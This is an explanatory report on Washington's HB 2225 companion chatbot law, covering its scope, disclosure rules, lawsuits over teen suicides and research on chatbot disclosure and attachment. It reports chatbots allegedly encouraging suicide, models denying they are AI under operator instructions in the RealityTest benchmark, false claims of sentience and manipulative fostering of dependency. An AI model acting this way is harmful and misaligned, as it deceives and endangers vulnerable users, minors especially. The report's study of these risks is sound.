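# Washington State's companion chatbot law (HB 2225)

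## What did Washington enact, and why?

Washington State's House Bill 2225 regulates AI companion chatbots, which are programs that talk in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user across conversations. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, together with HB 1170, a law on labelling AI-generated media (Hunton, 2026). HB 2225 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), as passed, places duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state or controls access to it. The operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming otherwise. It must also run a protocol for detecting and responding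 to suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, and publish the details along with the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. If the operator knows that a user is under 18, or directs the chatbot to minors, it must give the notice every hour and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and "manipulative engagement techniques", such as making a child feel guilty for wanting to log off. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets individuals sue.

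### What a companion chatbot is

People use companion chatbots more for company than for answers. The best known is Character.AI, where users message bots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. The bots include facial expressions and gestures in their replies, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report. Connecticut Public (2025) lists CHAI, Nomi and Replika as other apps where teenagers can role-play, look for help with mental health problems or just chat.

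A companion chatbot runs on a language model, software that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so operators add stored memory. The software saves details from earlier chats, such as a friend's name or a quarrel at home, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input the next time the user writes. When the bot asks on Thursday how Tuesday's exam went, it feels to the user as though someone remembered. Operators also add a persona, a written description of a character with a name, a history and a way of speaking. The software places it ahead of the user's messages so that the model answers in that voice. The bot is available at any hour.

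General-purpose chatbots can do all of this too. ChatGPT can save details across chats and will take on whatever tone or character a user asks for. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), an Elon University survey, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with general models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They confided in the models, asked for advice on important life issues and rehearsed romantic situations. A third of them, or about 9% of adults online, considered the bot a friend.

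Ferguson's office had these general-purpose products in mind from the beginning. The Washington Governor's Office's *Governor Ferguson announces slate of 6 Governor Request Bills for 2026* (2026) listed ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as examples of companion chatbots but did not list Character.AI. After the signing, Nickelsburg's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026) also reported that the law applies to services like ChatGPT and Claude.

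### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of AI companion use among American teenagers range from 12% to nearly three in four. The high figure comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for young people. Futurism reported that the survey covered 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and that 31% of them found talking to an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking to real friends. Common Sense Media described companions as "digital friends or characters", as distinct from AI assistants and homework tools. Connecticut Public reported that 52% were regular users by that description.

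The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in September and October 2025. It found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. But only 64% had used a chatbot for anything, which is fewer than the share who had supposedly used a companion a few months earlier. The two results are hard to reconcile if Common Sense Media's respondents understood "companion" as it intended. Many probably took the word to cover ordinary chatbots, so the three-in-four figure is best read as a loose upper bound.

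While the bill was before the legislature, a statistic circulated that one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships. *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots* (Sanford, 2026) attributes it to Common Sense Media and explains that these uses include romantic role-play, friendship, emotional support and conversation practice. *Washington Gov. Bob Ferguson calls for regulations on AI chatbot companions* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that about a third of teenagers were "relying on" a chatbot for emotional support. If this is the same statistic, the second article omits most of its qualifications, and Pew's 12% is the better guide to emotional support in particular.

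A newer Common Sense Media survey (2026) asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 about AI in general. About 86% used it, and more than a third of those users had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of the children who had done so said they sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do.

This use is less common among adults. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people, according to the Social Science Research Council. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share using chatbots for emotional support or advice is twice as high among adults under 30 as among all adults. Elon's much higher figure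 of 27% counts any significant social or emotional interaction and excludes adults who are not online.

The largest recent survey, by Gallup, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), a third had used AI as a companion, and about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to chatbots, chatbots affect their social lives, or something else accounts for both.

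### The deaths and the lawsuits

HB 2225 was one of six bills Governor Ferguson asked the legislature to pass in 2026, and his office described it as "partly in response to cases of youth suicides connected to AI chatbots". His policy adviser Beau Perschbacher told a House committee that the governor had read the press reports and talked about his own children when AI came up. At the signing, Ferguson spoke of teenagers "turning to these chatbots in times of distress" before ending their lives, as quoted in Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*.

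Much of this stems from the suicide of a Florida boy, Sewell Setzer III, in 2024, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that year, alleging that the platform was responsible. According to legal filings that Sanford cites, the boy had developed an intense emotional relationship with one of its chatbots, which told him to "please come home to me as soon as possible" shortly before he died. Other families then sued the company, accusing it of exposing their children to sexual content or of encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence.

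In early January 2026, about a week before the House committee took testimony on HB 2225, Character.AI agreed to settle five of these cases, including Garcia's. Google, where both of Character.AI's founders had gone back to work, settled too. Sewell's death and his strong attachment to a chatbot are widely reported. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death, and his mother's claim that the company is to blame remains an allegation.

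OpenAI was also facing wrongful-death suits by then. In the best-known suit, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied causing his death. When Nickelsburg reported on Washington's bill in January 2026, a case over a teenager's suicide involving ChatGPT was still in litigation. Washington's legislators therefore acted on complaints, chat transcripts and news stories, without a verdict against either company.

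The Washington Technology Industry Association objected to that. Its director of government affairs, Amy Harris, warned the committee against "legislating based on rare, horrific outliers" and said that the human factors behind suicide are deeply complex. She had a point about the evidence, because lawsuits show what a chatbot wrote to particular teenagers and surveys count users, but neither gives a rate of harm. State Senator Lisa Wellman, who sponsored the Senate version of the bill, argued that the suicides were "the visible part" of the harm and that other children were emotionally devastated without being counted. She may be right, though nobody in the debate had figures for this. She also said she had seen nothing she would call "responsible oversight" in the products already on the market, an argument that doesn't depend on the rate of harm.

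### What the legislature found

Section 1 of the law sets out the legislature's reasons in more cautious terms than those used in the speeches. The legislature acknowledges that companion chatbots "may offer benefits", including easily accessible emotional support, but judges the risks to be significant, especially for minors. It says that long, personalized conversations that adapt to the user's emotions may influence what the user believes, feels and does. For minors, it sees a greater risk that the line between human and machine will blur, "potentially leading to" emotional dependency, exposure to sexual material, or the reinforcement of harmful thoughts, including thoughts of suicide. The legislature does not claim in this section that a chatbot has caused a death.

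The legislature makes a bolder claim about why chatbots need their own law. It finds that, unlike social media or video games, they are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". Section 1 cites no research for this or anything else, which is ordinary for legislative findings. "Uniquely" is also open to argument, since some video games have long offered players scripted romances, although a language model can respond to anything the player types.

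Washington regulated companion chatbots rather than banning them, even for children, which fits the admission about benefits. The law's stated intent is to require disclosure, set up safeguards for users in crisis, add protections for minors and make suicide prevention efforts more transparent, while "fostering responsible innovation". The statement of intent does not mention manipulative engagement techniques, but the law's provisions on them plainly stem from the worry about emotional dependency.

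### Character.AI since the lawsuits

Character.AI, the company most closely tied to the bill, had already gone further than the bill would. In October 2025 it announced that it would block users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its bots and let them create only one-time stories and videos. It also added pop-ups that point users to mental health resources. While the bill was pending, the company's head of safety engineering told Sanford that it was reviewing the proposal and welcomed working with lawmakers.

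Character.AI did not last the year as an independent business. Former Google employees Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas launched it in 2021, and by 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a company court filing that lists high costs first and says that these, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", contributed to the cash shortage.

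The sale raised a new problem because the assets included years of intimate conversations. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, made the opening bid of $10 million for the platform and its user data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale, saying the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, joined a bipartisan group of states in asking that any sale include protections for children and consumers (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI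 bankruptcy*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a non-exclusive license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the new owner will keep the service running and that adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8. If it approves them, the company expects to close on or about December 31, 2026, the day before HB 2225 takes effect.

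## Which chatbots and companies does the law cover?

HB 2225 covers any product that fits the definition of an AI companion chatbot in section 2. The definition depends on what the system can do and does not mention marketing or the product's main purpose, so a company cannot avoid the law just by calling its chatbot an assistant.

### The definition

A companion chatbot must be an artificial intelligence system, which the Washington State Legislature defines as one that relies on machine learning. Anything that runs on a language model meets this requirement, but the law doesn't cover a bot that picks its answers from a fixed script. The system must also have a natural language interface, which lets people type or speak to it in ordinary sentences.

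The law covers a chatbot only if its responses are "adaptive" and "human-like", "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". The law gives no examples of these features, meaning human traits in something that is not human. A name, a face and a backstory would surely count, but it is less clear whether saying "I" is enough. A chatbot may not need such features to be covered, because "including" usually introduces an example, not a further condition. Nearly every modern chatbot gives adaptive, human-like answers, so this part of the definition excludes few of them.

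Most disputes will be about the last condition, that the chatbot is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law does not define "relationship", which could mean a weak connection, like a pharmacist's with a regular customer, or a much stronger one, like friendship. The legislature's findings about emotional dependency and imitated intimacy favor the strong sense, but the exclusion for business bots favors the weak one. A business bot loses that exclusion if it sustains a relationship and also produces outputs likely to cause an emotional response. If "relationship" already meant an emotional bond, the emotional-response requirement would add almost nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The weak sense is therefore probably the better reading, though a court could disagree.

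The law also doesn't define "interaction." It requires a notice at the start of an interaction and then every three hours, which suggests that an interaction is a whole session, not a single message. If so, a chatbot would have to carry something over from one session to the next to be covered, most obviously through stored memory.

The law covers a romantic companion app on either reading, because the app has a persona, remembers the user and is designed to keep a relationship going.

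### Operators and users

An operator is any person or organization, wherever it is based, that makes a companion chatbot available in Washington or controls access to it. The law sets no minimum for users, employees, or revenue, so on paper a student who releases a companion chatbot as a hobby has the same duties as OpenAI.

A user is someone who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use" and is not an operator, a developer or an agent of one. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) conclude from this in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* that the law does not cover internal workplace tools or services between businesses. But the definition depends on what the person is doing, so the same product can be covered in one use and not in another. An employee who asks an office assistant to format a spreadsheet is not a user, but may become one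 by talking to it about a divorce.

Many chatbots involve two companies, one that supplies the language model and another that builds an app on it. The app company is an operator because it makes the chatbot available to the public. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer reads California's similar definition the same way in *Client Insight*, saying that the duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to consumers, even if the chatbot runs largely on another company's technology.

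The model supplier is probably not an operator of that app. The bill as first filed (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill 2225*, 2026) also counted anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot as an operator, but the legislature later removed that word. The final definition of a user still mentions operators and developers separately, which suggests they are different. But a supplier can cut off the app's access to its model, and a plaintiff could argue that this amounts to controlling access to the chatbot. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the reference to control may slightly widen the meaning of "operator".

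That argument is stronger against a vendor that hosts a finished chatbot for a retailer. The vendor controls access and the retailer makes the bot available, so both look like operators. The law does not divide the duties between them. A company's role can also differ by product. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT but may only be the supplier for another company's app.

### The four exclusions

Section 2 exempts certain business bots, video game bots, voice devices and educational tools. The law covers a product that isn't exempt only if it meets the definition of a companion chatbot.

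The law excludes bots used only for customer service, technical help, internal research, business operations, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". A bot loses this exclusion if it both sustains a relationship across interactions and generates outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. The exclusion for stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, is stricter because a device loses it by doing either.

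| What the product does | Business bot | Stand-alone voice device |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sustains a relationship nor generates emotional outputs | Exempt | Exempt |
| Only sustains a relationship | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Only generates emotional outputs | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Does both | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The difference matters mainly for products that sustain a relationship without provoking emotion in users. A business bot of this kind is exempt, but a smart speaker is not. A product that cannot sustain a relationship falls outside the definition of a companion chatbot anyway, however emotional its outputs are. The voice-device exclusion therefore has very little effect. It covers only speakers that do not sustain a relationship, and most of those were never companion chatbots. It might exempt a speaker that has a memory feature but does not use it.

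The statute exempts a physical device that works as a speaker and voice command interface. An assistant app on a phone or laptop does not qualify. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists "general virtual assistants" among the exclusions, which is much broader than the statute's wording.

#### A retailer's service bot that remembers customers

The business exclusion should cover a retailer's bot that greets a shopper by name, recalls last month's return and offers to reorder the same printer ink. The bot sustains a relationship in the weak sense, but reordering ink stirs little emotion. The exclusion is less certain if the retailer gives the bot a warm personality and has it ask how the shopper's new baby is sleeping. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns in *A view from DC* that companies using chatbots to build brand loyalty or engagement may easily stray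 into "companion" territory.

How far the retailer can go is uncertain. Pinto and Nalaschi point out that the law does not specify what counts as emotional or who would measure it. Under a literal reading, a refused refund might count, since it is likely to make the customer angry. A court would probably look for something closer to attachment, but the text does not require that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) raised a related question about whether repeated customer interactions could count as "sustained" under California's law.

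MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) suggests that lawsuits could test whether customer service bots meet the definition. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) advises companies with purely functional chatbots to consider safeguards that stop users from building an ongoing relationship with the bot. For the retailer, the simplest safeguard is to have the bot remember orders but not personal details, such as a customer's baby.

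#### A video game character

A game bot is exempt if it can only give replies related to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on anything unrelated to the game. For example, an innkeeper character that talks only about rooms and quests is exempt. It loses the exemption if it will also talk with a player about a bad day at school, and the law probably covers it if it remembers that conversation in the next session.

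The word "cannot" makes the exclusion hard to meet, because players are good at getting language models to ignore their instructions. The exclusion also appears to rule out mental health as a topic even when it is part of the story. A character in a game about grief could therefore lose the exclusion while following the plot, if its dialogue is AI-generated rather than scripted.

#### A school tutor

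The legislature added the exclusion for "narrowly tailored educational tools" late in the process. It covers tools in school or instructional settings whose only purpose is to support specific learning objectives in line with a curriculum, provided they don't offer "open-ended conversational companionship". For example, a chatbot that teaches fractions and remembers which problems a pupil got wrong is exempt in the classroom. It is less certain whether the exemption applies when the pupil uses it for homework, because the home may not count as an instructional setting.

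A tutor that chats about a pupil's weekend to keep them motivated could lose the exclusion, and Gluck also expects that more interactive tools could fall within the law. ChatGPT does not qualify for the exclusion, even if a pupil uses it only for algebra, because OpenAI did not design it solely for a curriculum.

A school district that gives pupils accounts for a general AI assistant might be an operator, because it arguably controls access to the assistant. An earlier text from the Washington State Legislature excluded "educational entities" from the definition of operator, but the final law does not. The district's best defense may be that schoolwork is not "personal use".

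### Are general assistants covered?

The Washington Governor's Office gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples in an announcement just before the session began. The announcement is good evidence of what the governor wanted but weaker evidence of what the law means, because the bill had a different definition at the time. That definition described a system that retains information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted personal or emotional questions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. General assistants mostly respond to what people ask, so the governor's examples fit the original bill rather poorly, though they fit the final law better.

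An assistant with memory gives human-like answers and can resume a conversation a week later. That meets the definition if "relationship" has its weak sense. Even in the strong sense, the system only has to be able to sustain a relationship, and about 9% of online adults in Elon University's survey considered a general-purpose chatbot a friend. The business exclusion doesn't cover these assistants because it is limited to bots that serve only the listed business purposes, and people use these assistants for nearly everything.

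Several lawyers and analysts read the definition broadly. Pinto and Nalaschi write that it could arguably cover many common chatbots as long as they recognize users between sessions. Gluck thinks this kind of definition may cover tutors and assistants even if companionship is not their main function. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the range of covered operators as potentially broad.

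Others read the law more narrowly. BakerHostetler argues that the legislature wanted a narrow definition and cites the exclusions as evidence. The exclusions show that the legislature wanted to spare certain limited tools, but none describes a general assistant. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* presents the law as aimed at bots that simulate emotional relationships, and suggests asking whether a bot's primary purpose is business or social. The question is sensible for a company sorting its products, but the statutory definition has no primary-purpose test.

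A company could also cite an analysis of California's chatbot bill, SB 243, written for that state's legislature. The analysis contrasted general-use models like ChatGPT and Gemini with platforms that companies explicitly market as companions, such as Replika and Character.ai. Washington's bill was largely modeled on SB 243, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Still, the analysis would be weak support, because Washington's definition leaves out marketing and its courts do not have to follow another state's legislative analysis. Washington also omitted California's requirement that a chatbot be capable of meeting a user's "social needs", which would have given companies that make general assistants another argument.

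The bill's earlier versions offer another clue, though an ambiguous one, about whether the law covers general assistants. The original bill and the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) exempted "underlying general purpose AI models" unless companies offered them as companions or the models behaved like companions. The legislature may have dropped this exemption to make sure that the law reached general assistants. Or it may have found the exemption unnecessary after removing "develops" from the definition of operator, since the law then mostly didn't reach companies that only supplied models.

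The law probably covers a general assistant with memory, and a company that assumes otherwise is taking a considerable risk. Washington's law has no express exemption for general assistants, whereas NPR found that some state chatbot laws enacted in 2026 contain language that will exempt most popular chatbots. A user turning memory off probably doesn't change whether the assistant is covered, because the system is still capable of remembering. An assistant with no memory feature is more likely to fall outside the law, although people can often reopen an old conversation and continue it, which might be enough to sustain a relationship.

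### The complaint about vagueness

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked whether the Senate's version of the original bill would apply to customer service bots, productivity tools with a conversational interface, or wellness apps that respond to users' goals and progress. It objected in particular to the phrase "personal or emotion-based questions", which the legislature later removed.

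The final text only partly resolves CCIA's questions. It excludes ordinary customer service bots, and it excludes productivity tools if they serve only a business's purposes. Wellness apps have no exclusion, and the law probably covers one that follows someone's progress for months and chats with them about it, such as a running coach.

Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argued that vague definitions would turn compliance into "a guessing game". It asked for objective requirements that a company could test against specific product features. Its examples came from the rules on minors, such as the ban on "excessive praise", but the criticism applies at least as well to "relationship" and "emotional responses". The law doesn't direct any agency to write clarifying rules, so the courts will have to decide what these words mean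 after somebody sues.

Other states may help clarify which products the law covers. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of the 12 state companion chatbot laws depend on human-like features and sustained relationships. California's law is already in effect, so its courts may interpret the wording first. Until then, cautious companies will probably treat doubtful products as companion chatbots. For a bot that serves adults, this means giving the notice, running a crisis protocol and publishing a count of referrals. A large retailer can do this easily, but it is more of a burden for a small developer.

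### The case for a definition based on capability

The original definition was more specific but easy to design around. A companion chatbot had to show all three behaviors, so avoiding one of them would have been enough to escape the law. Jon Pincus, who runs the Nexus of Privacy newsletter, explained to legislators in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* how a developer could avoid unprompted questions. The chatbot could make leading statements instead, or say it had a question but wasn't sure whether the user wanted to hear it, and wait for an invitation. Pincus suggested rewording or deleting the condition about questions, and the legislature eventually replaced the whole definition.

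A test based on marketing would be even easier to evade, and it would miss some of the cases that prompted the bill, such as that of Adam Raine, whose parents are suing over ChatGPT, a general assistant. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act has a narrower scope. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the act's definitions. For the European Union, *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, recommends an approach close to Washington's, in which regulators would classify AI services as high-risk if they have "significant relationship-forming potential".

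The drawback is that more and more products have the capability. Zweifel-Keegan expects that every company will soon deal with consumers through some kind of chatbot, and that these bots will become more conversational. As memory becomes a standard feature, the definition will include products that nobody would call a companion, and whether the law covers a product will more often depend on the exclusions.

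A capability test can be more precise than this one. The legislature could have defined "relationship" by whether a system stores personal details about a user and brings them up in later sessions, which an engineer could check in an afternoon. OpenAI could then tell without a lawsuit that the law still covers ChatGPT with memory.

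## What must a chatbot tell its users, and do reminders help?

Section 3 of HB 2225 requires a clear and conspicuous notice that a chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The notice must appear at the beginning of the interaction and at least every three hours during "continued interaction", or every hour if the user is a known minor or the chatbot is directed to minors.

Suppose someone chats with a companion app from 4:00 to 7:30 pm without a break. An adult gets two notices, at 4:00 and 7:00. A known minor gets four, at 4:00, 5:00, 6:00 and 7:00. A 15-year-old whose age the operator doesn't know gets the adult schedule, unless the app is directed to minors.

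Washington requires the notice even when users already know they are talking to a chatbot. Oregon requires one only if a user would believe they were interacting with a natural person, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Washington's law does not fix the wording, so a line such as "This character is AI-generated and not human" should be enough. The Reason Foundation, which disliked much of the bill, called this requirement "far more concrete" than the rules on a chatbot's tone. This is true of the notice's content, but the law is less clear about its timing.

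### When an interaction begins and ends

The law doesn't define "interaction", "continued", or "continuous", the word it uses in the rule for minors. The missing definitions matter only when a chat is interrupted, as most are. For example, a user might start on her phone at 4:00, stop for dinner at 5:00, resume on a laptop at 6:30, and come back the next morning.

The easiest case is a user who returns the next morning, which probably starts a new interaction. The law's definition refers to a relationship across multiple interactions, so an interaction must be shorter than the relationship. Fisher Phillips and Morgan Lewis both say that the notice is due at the start of "every" interaction, but the statute's wording is "the interaction". In January 2026, the Washington State Legislature considered a substitute bill that also required a notice "whenever the user engages in a new session".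 The legislature later dropped that line, so an operator could argue that a new session needs no notice of its own. More likely, the legislature dropped it because it repeated the requirement to give notice at the beginning of the interaction.

The dinner break is harder. If it ends the interaction, the user gets a fresh notice at 6:30. If it doesn't, the next notice is due at 7:00 if the break counts toward the interval, or at 8:30 if only time spent chatting counts. "Continuous", the word in the rule for minors, usually means without a break, while "continued", the word in the adult rule, can describe something resumed after one. On a strict reading, a minor who takes five minutes off every 50 minutes might never reach an hour of continuous interaction. If those breaks don't start a new interaction, the minor would see only one notice all evening. A court would probably reject that result,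 because the legislature plainly wanted minors to get more reminders than adults. The difference in wording may be accidental. Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts First of Its Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* uses "continuous" for the adult rule as well.

The law also doesn't specify whether switching to a laptop starts a new interaction. An operator can avoid all these questions by showing the notice whenever a user opens the chat on any device, and by timing the next notice from the last one shown on the account, counting any breaks. Some users will then see more notices than the law requires.

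### How an operator can deliver the notice

The simplest method is a permanent banner, such as a line of text under the message box. An operator could argue that this meets the requirement to give notice at least every three hours, because the banner never disappears. But people stop noticing text that never changes, and a court may doubt that the banner is still conspicuous in the third hour. Someone talking to the app with the phone in a pocket also won't see it.

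A timed system message is more dependable than a reminder generated by the language model, because the app's ordinary software inserts it. In a voice conversation, the software has to read the message aloud, preferably in a different voice from the character's. The main weakness is that users can swipe a pop-up away without reading it.

An operator could also have the chatbot give the notice in its own words. This method interrupts the conversation least but is the riskiest. A language model has no access to the elapsed time unless the software supplies it, and in a long conversation it may stop following an instruction given at the start. In role-play, the chatbot may deliver the notice as a joke or retract it in the next sentence.

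### The ban on claiming to be human

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from producing anything else that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. The substitute bill would have banned such claims outright. The legislature added "reasonable measures" in the next version, so a single prohibited statement does not automatically break the law. Pinto and Nalaschi omit the qualifier from their summary, which makes the duty sound absolute.

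Chatbots often fail to disclose that they are AI when asked. For *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. They then asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the most direct questions from those responses, with each model playing a role such as a bank's service agent or a companion. The text models disclosed that they were AI 8% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models 10% to 57%.

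The researchers then varied the operator's instructions to the three best models of each kind:

| Instruction to the model | Share of answers disclosing AI |
|---|---|
| No role or scenario | 75–91% |
| A role to play | 52–78% |
| A role, plus "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |

Telling the models to "always stay in character" also lowered disclosure, but less than the outright ban did. These rates overstate how often a chatbot would violate Washington's law, because the benchmark counts an evasive answer as a failure, while the law targets false claims and contradictions. Companies have also released newer models since. Still, an operator that tells its chatbot never to admit to being AI could hardly call its measures reasonable. On services where users write their own characters, the operator would need a standing instruction that overrides what the user wrote.

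Long conversations make testing harder. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose much more often than at the start, much less often, or about as often, depending on the topic. An operator that tests only opening exchanges learns little about how often the model will disclose in the third hour. Voice may also reduce disclosure. The four models the researchers tested in both speech and writing disclosed 1 to 10 percentage points less often in speech, although the spoken and written questions were not the same.

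Role-play with a human character also raises a legal problem. If a user asks a chatbot playing a starship captain whether he is a man or an android, the answer "a man" fits the story but is also a false claim to be human. The law has no exception for fiction. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a sensible rule. The chatbot stays in character for questions like "Are you the captain of the starship?" or "What was your childhood like?", but steps out when the user sincerely asks whether it is an AI. It can then offer to resume the story. An operator that followed this rule would have a good case that its measures were reasonable, though a plaintiff could argue that an invented childhood conflicts with the notice.

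The rule also depends on users asking. Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, and 37% made no explicit attempt to find out. Many of the people in the second group instead played along, looked for confirmation in the context or ended the conversation. The timed notice is therefore useful even if the chatbot answers every direct question honestly.

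### Being attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is

A notice can correct a false belief, and some people need that. In a survey of 503 people in the UK for *RealityTest*, 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of these cases involved customer service, however. Of the 356 reports the researchers gathered from the survey and Reddit, only seven concerned companions or therapy. The researchers say awareness "may fade" in companion use, but seven reports are weak evidence for that.

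Many companion users know the chatbot is artificial and are attached to it anyway. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that Replika users knew the chatbot was a construct, yet most reported emotional connections similar to or stronger than those with people. Some felt morally responsible for it whether or not they believed it had human-like abilities. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that such users show all four signs psychologists use to recognize attachment. They want to stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with their lives. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a study in which Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

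A chatbot can also encourage attachment without pretending to be a person. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for the companions' emotional well-being. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of 582 Replika forum posts in which some users put the chatbot's supposed needs ahead of their own. Pincus told legislators that a notice every three hours was not enough when a chatbot constantly refers to itself in the first person.

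Some users know the chatbot is software but believe it is conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. All of them had received messages that misrepresented the chatbot's sentience or abilities, and 15 had expressed romantic interest in it. The researchers chose these people because of their delusions, so the figures don't show how common the problem is among chatbot users.

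Washington's notice does not address this belief. A chatbot that tells an adult "I am a conscious AI, and I love you" has not claimed to be human, so section 3 probably allows it. Morgan Lewis lists false claims of sentience among what operators must prevent with minors, but the law's text does not mention sentience. Its ban on manipulative engagement techniques would cover the declaration of love if the user were a known minor. New York's reminder comes closer to addressing this belief because it must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human*).

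### What experiments show about disclosure

The best evidence on attachment comes from a randomized trial, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). In the part that tested labels, 334 students aged 18 to 35 answered eight personal questions in writing and read a partner's answers to them. People had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and a language model had written the rest. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of increasingly overlapping circles.

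Participants who believed their partner was an AI gave an average rating of 3.72, compared with 4.17 among those who believed it was human. This is a small gap, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI label also shortened participants' answers from about 198 words to 182. Answer length was the closest the trial came to measuring time spent. But people who were told they were talking to an AI still felt about one point closer to it by the end of the conversation.

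The effect of Washington's notice on companion users is probably smaller still. The trial compared people who thought they were talking to a human with people who didn't, but most companion users know from the start that they are talking to a chatbot. Participants saw the label before a single conversation with a stranger, whereas companion users would see Washington's notice every three hours, sometimes months into a relationship. The researchers also excluded anyone with mental health problems, so the trial provides little evidence about the users who most worry legislators.

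Evidence on trust is weaker. Kleinert and colleagues measured it with a game played for real money, but so many participants handed over the maximum amount that the researchers dropped the analysis. *From AI labels to trust* found that labels on AI-generated videos made them seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes earlier work in which people found AI-written responses less empathetic when they were labeled as AI. A label can therefore make a chatbot's sympathy feel less valuable without making users more careful about its advice.

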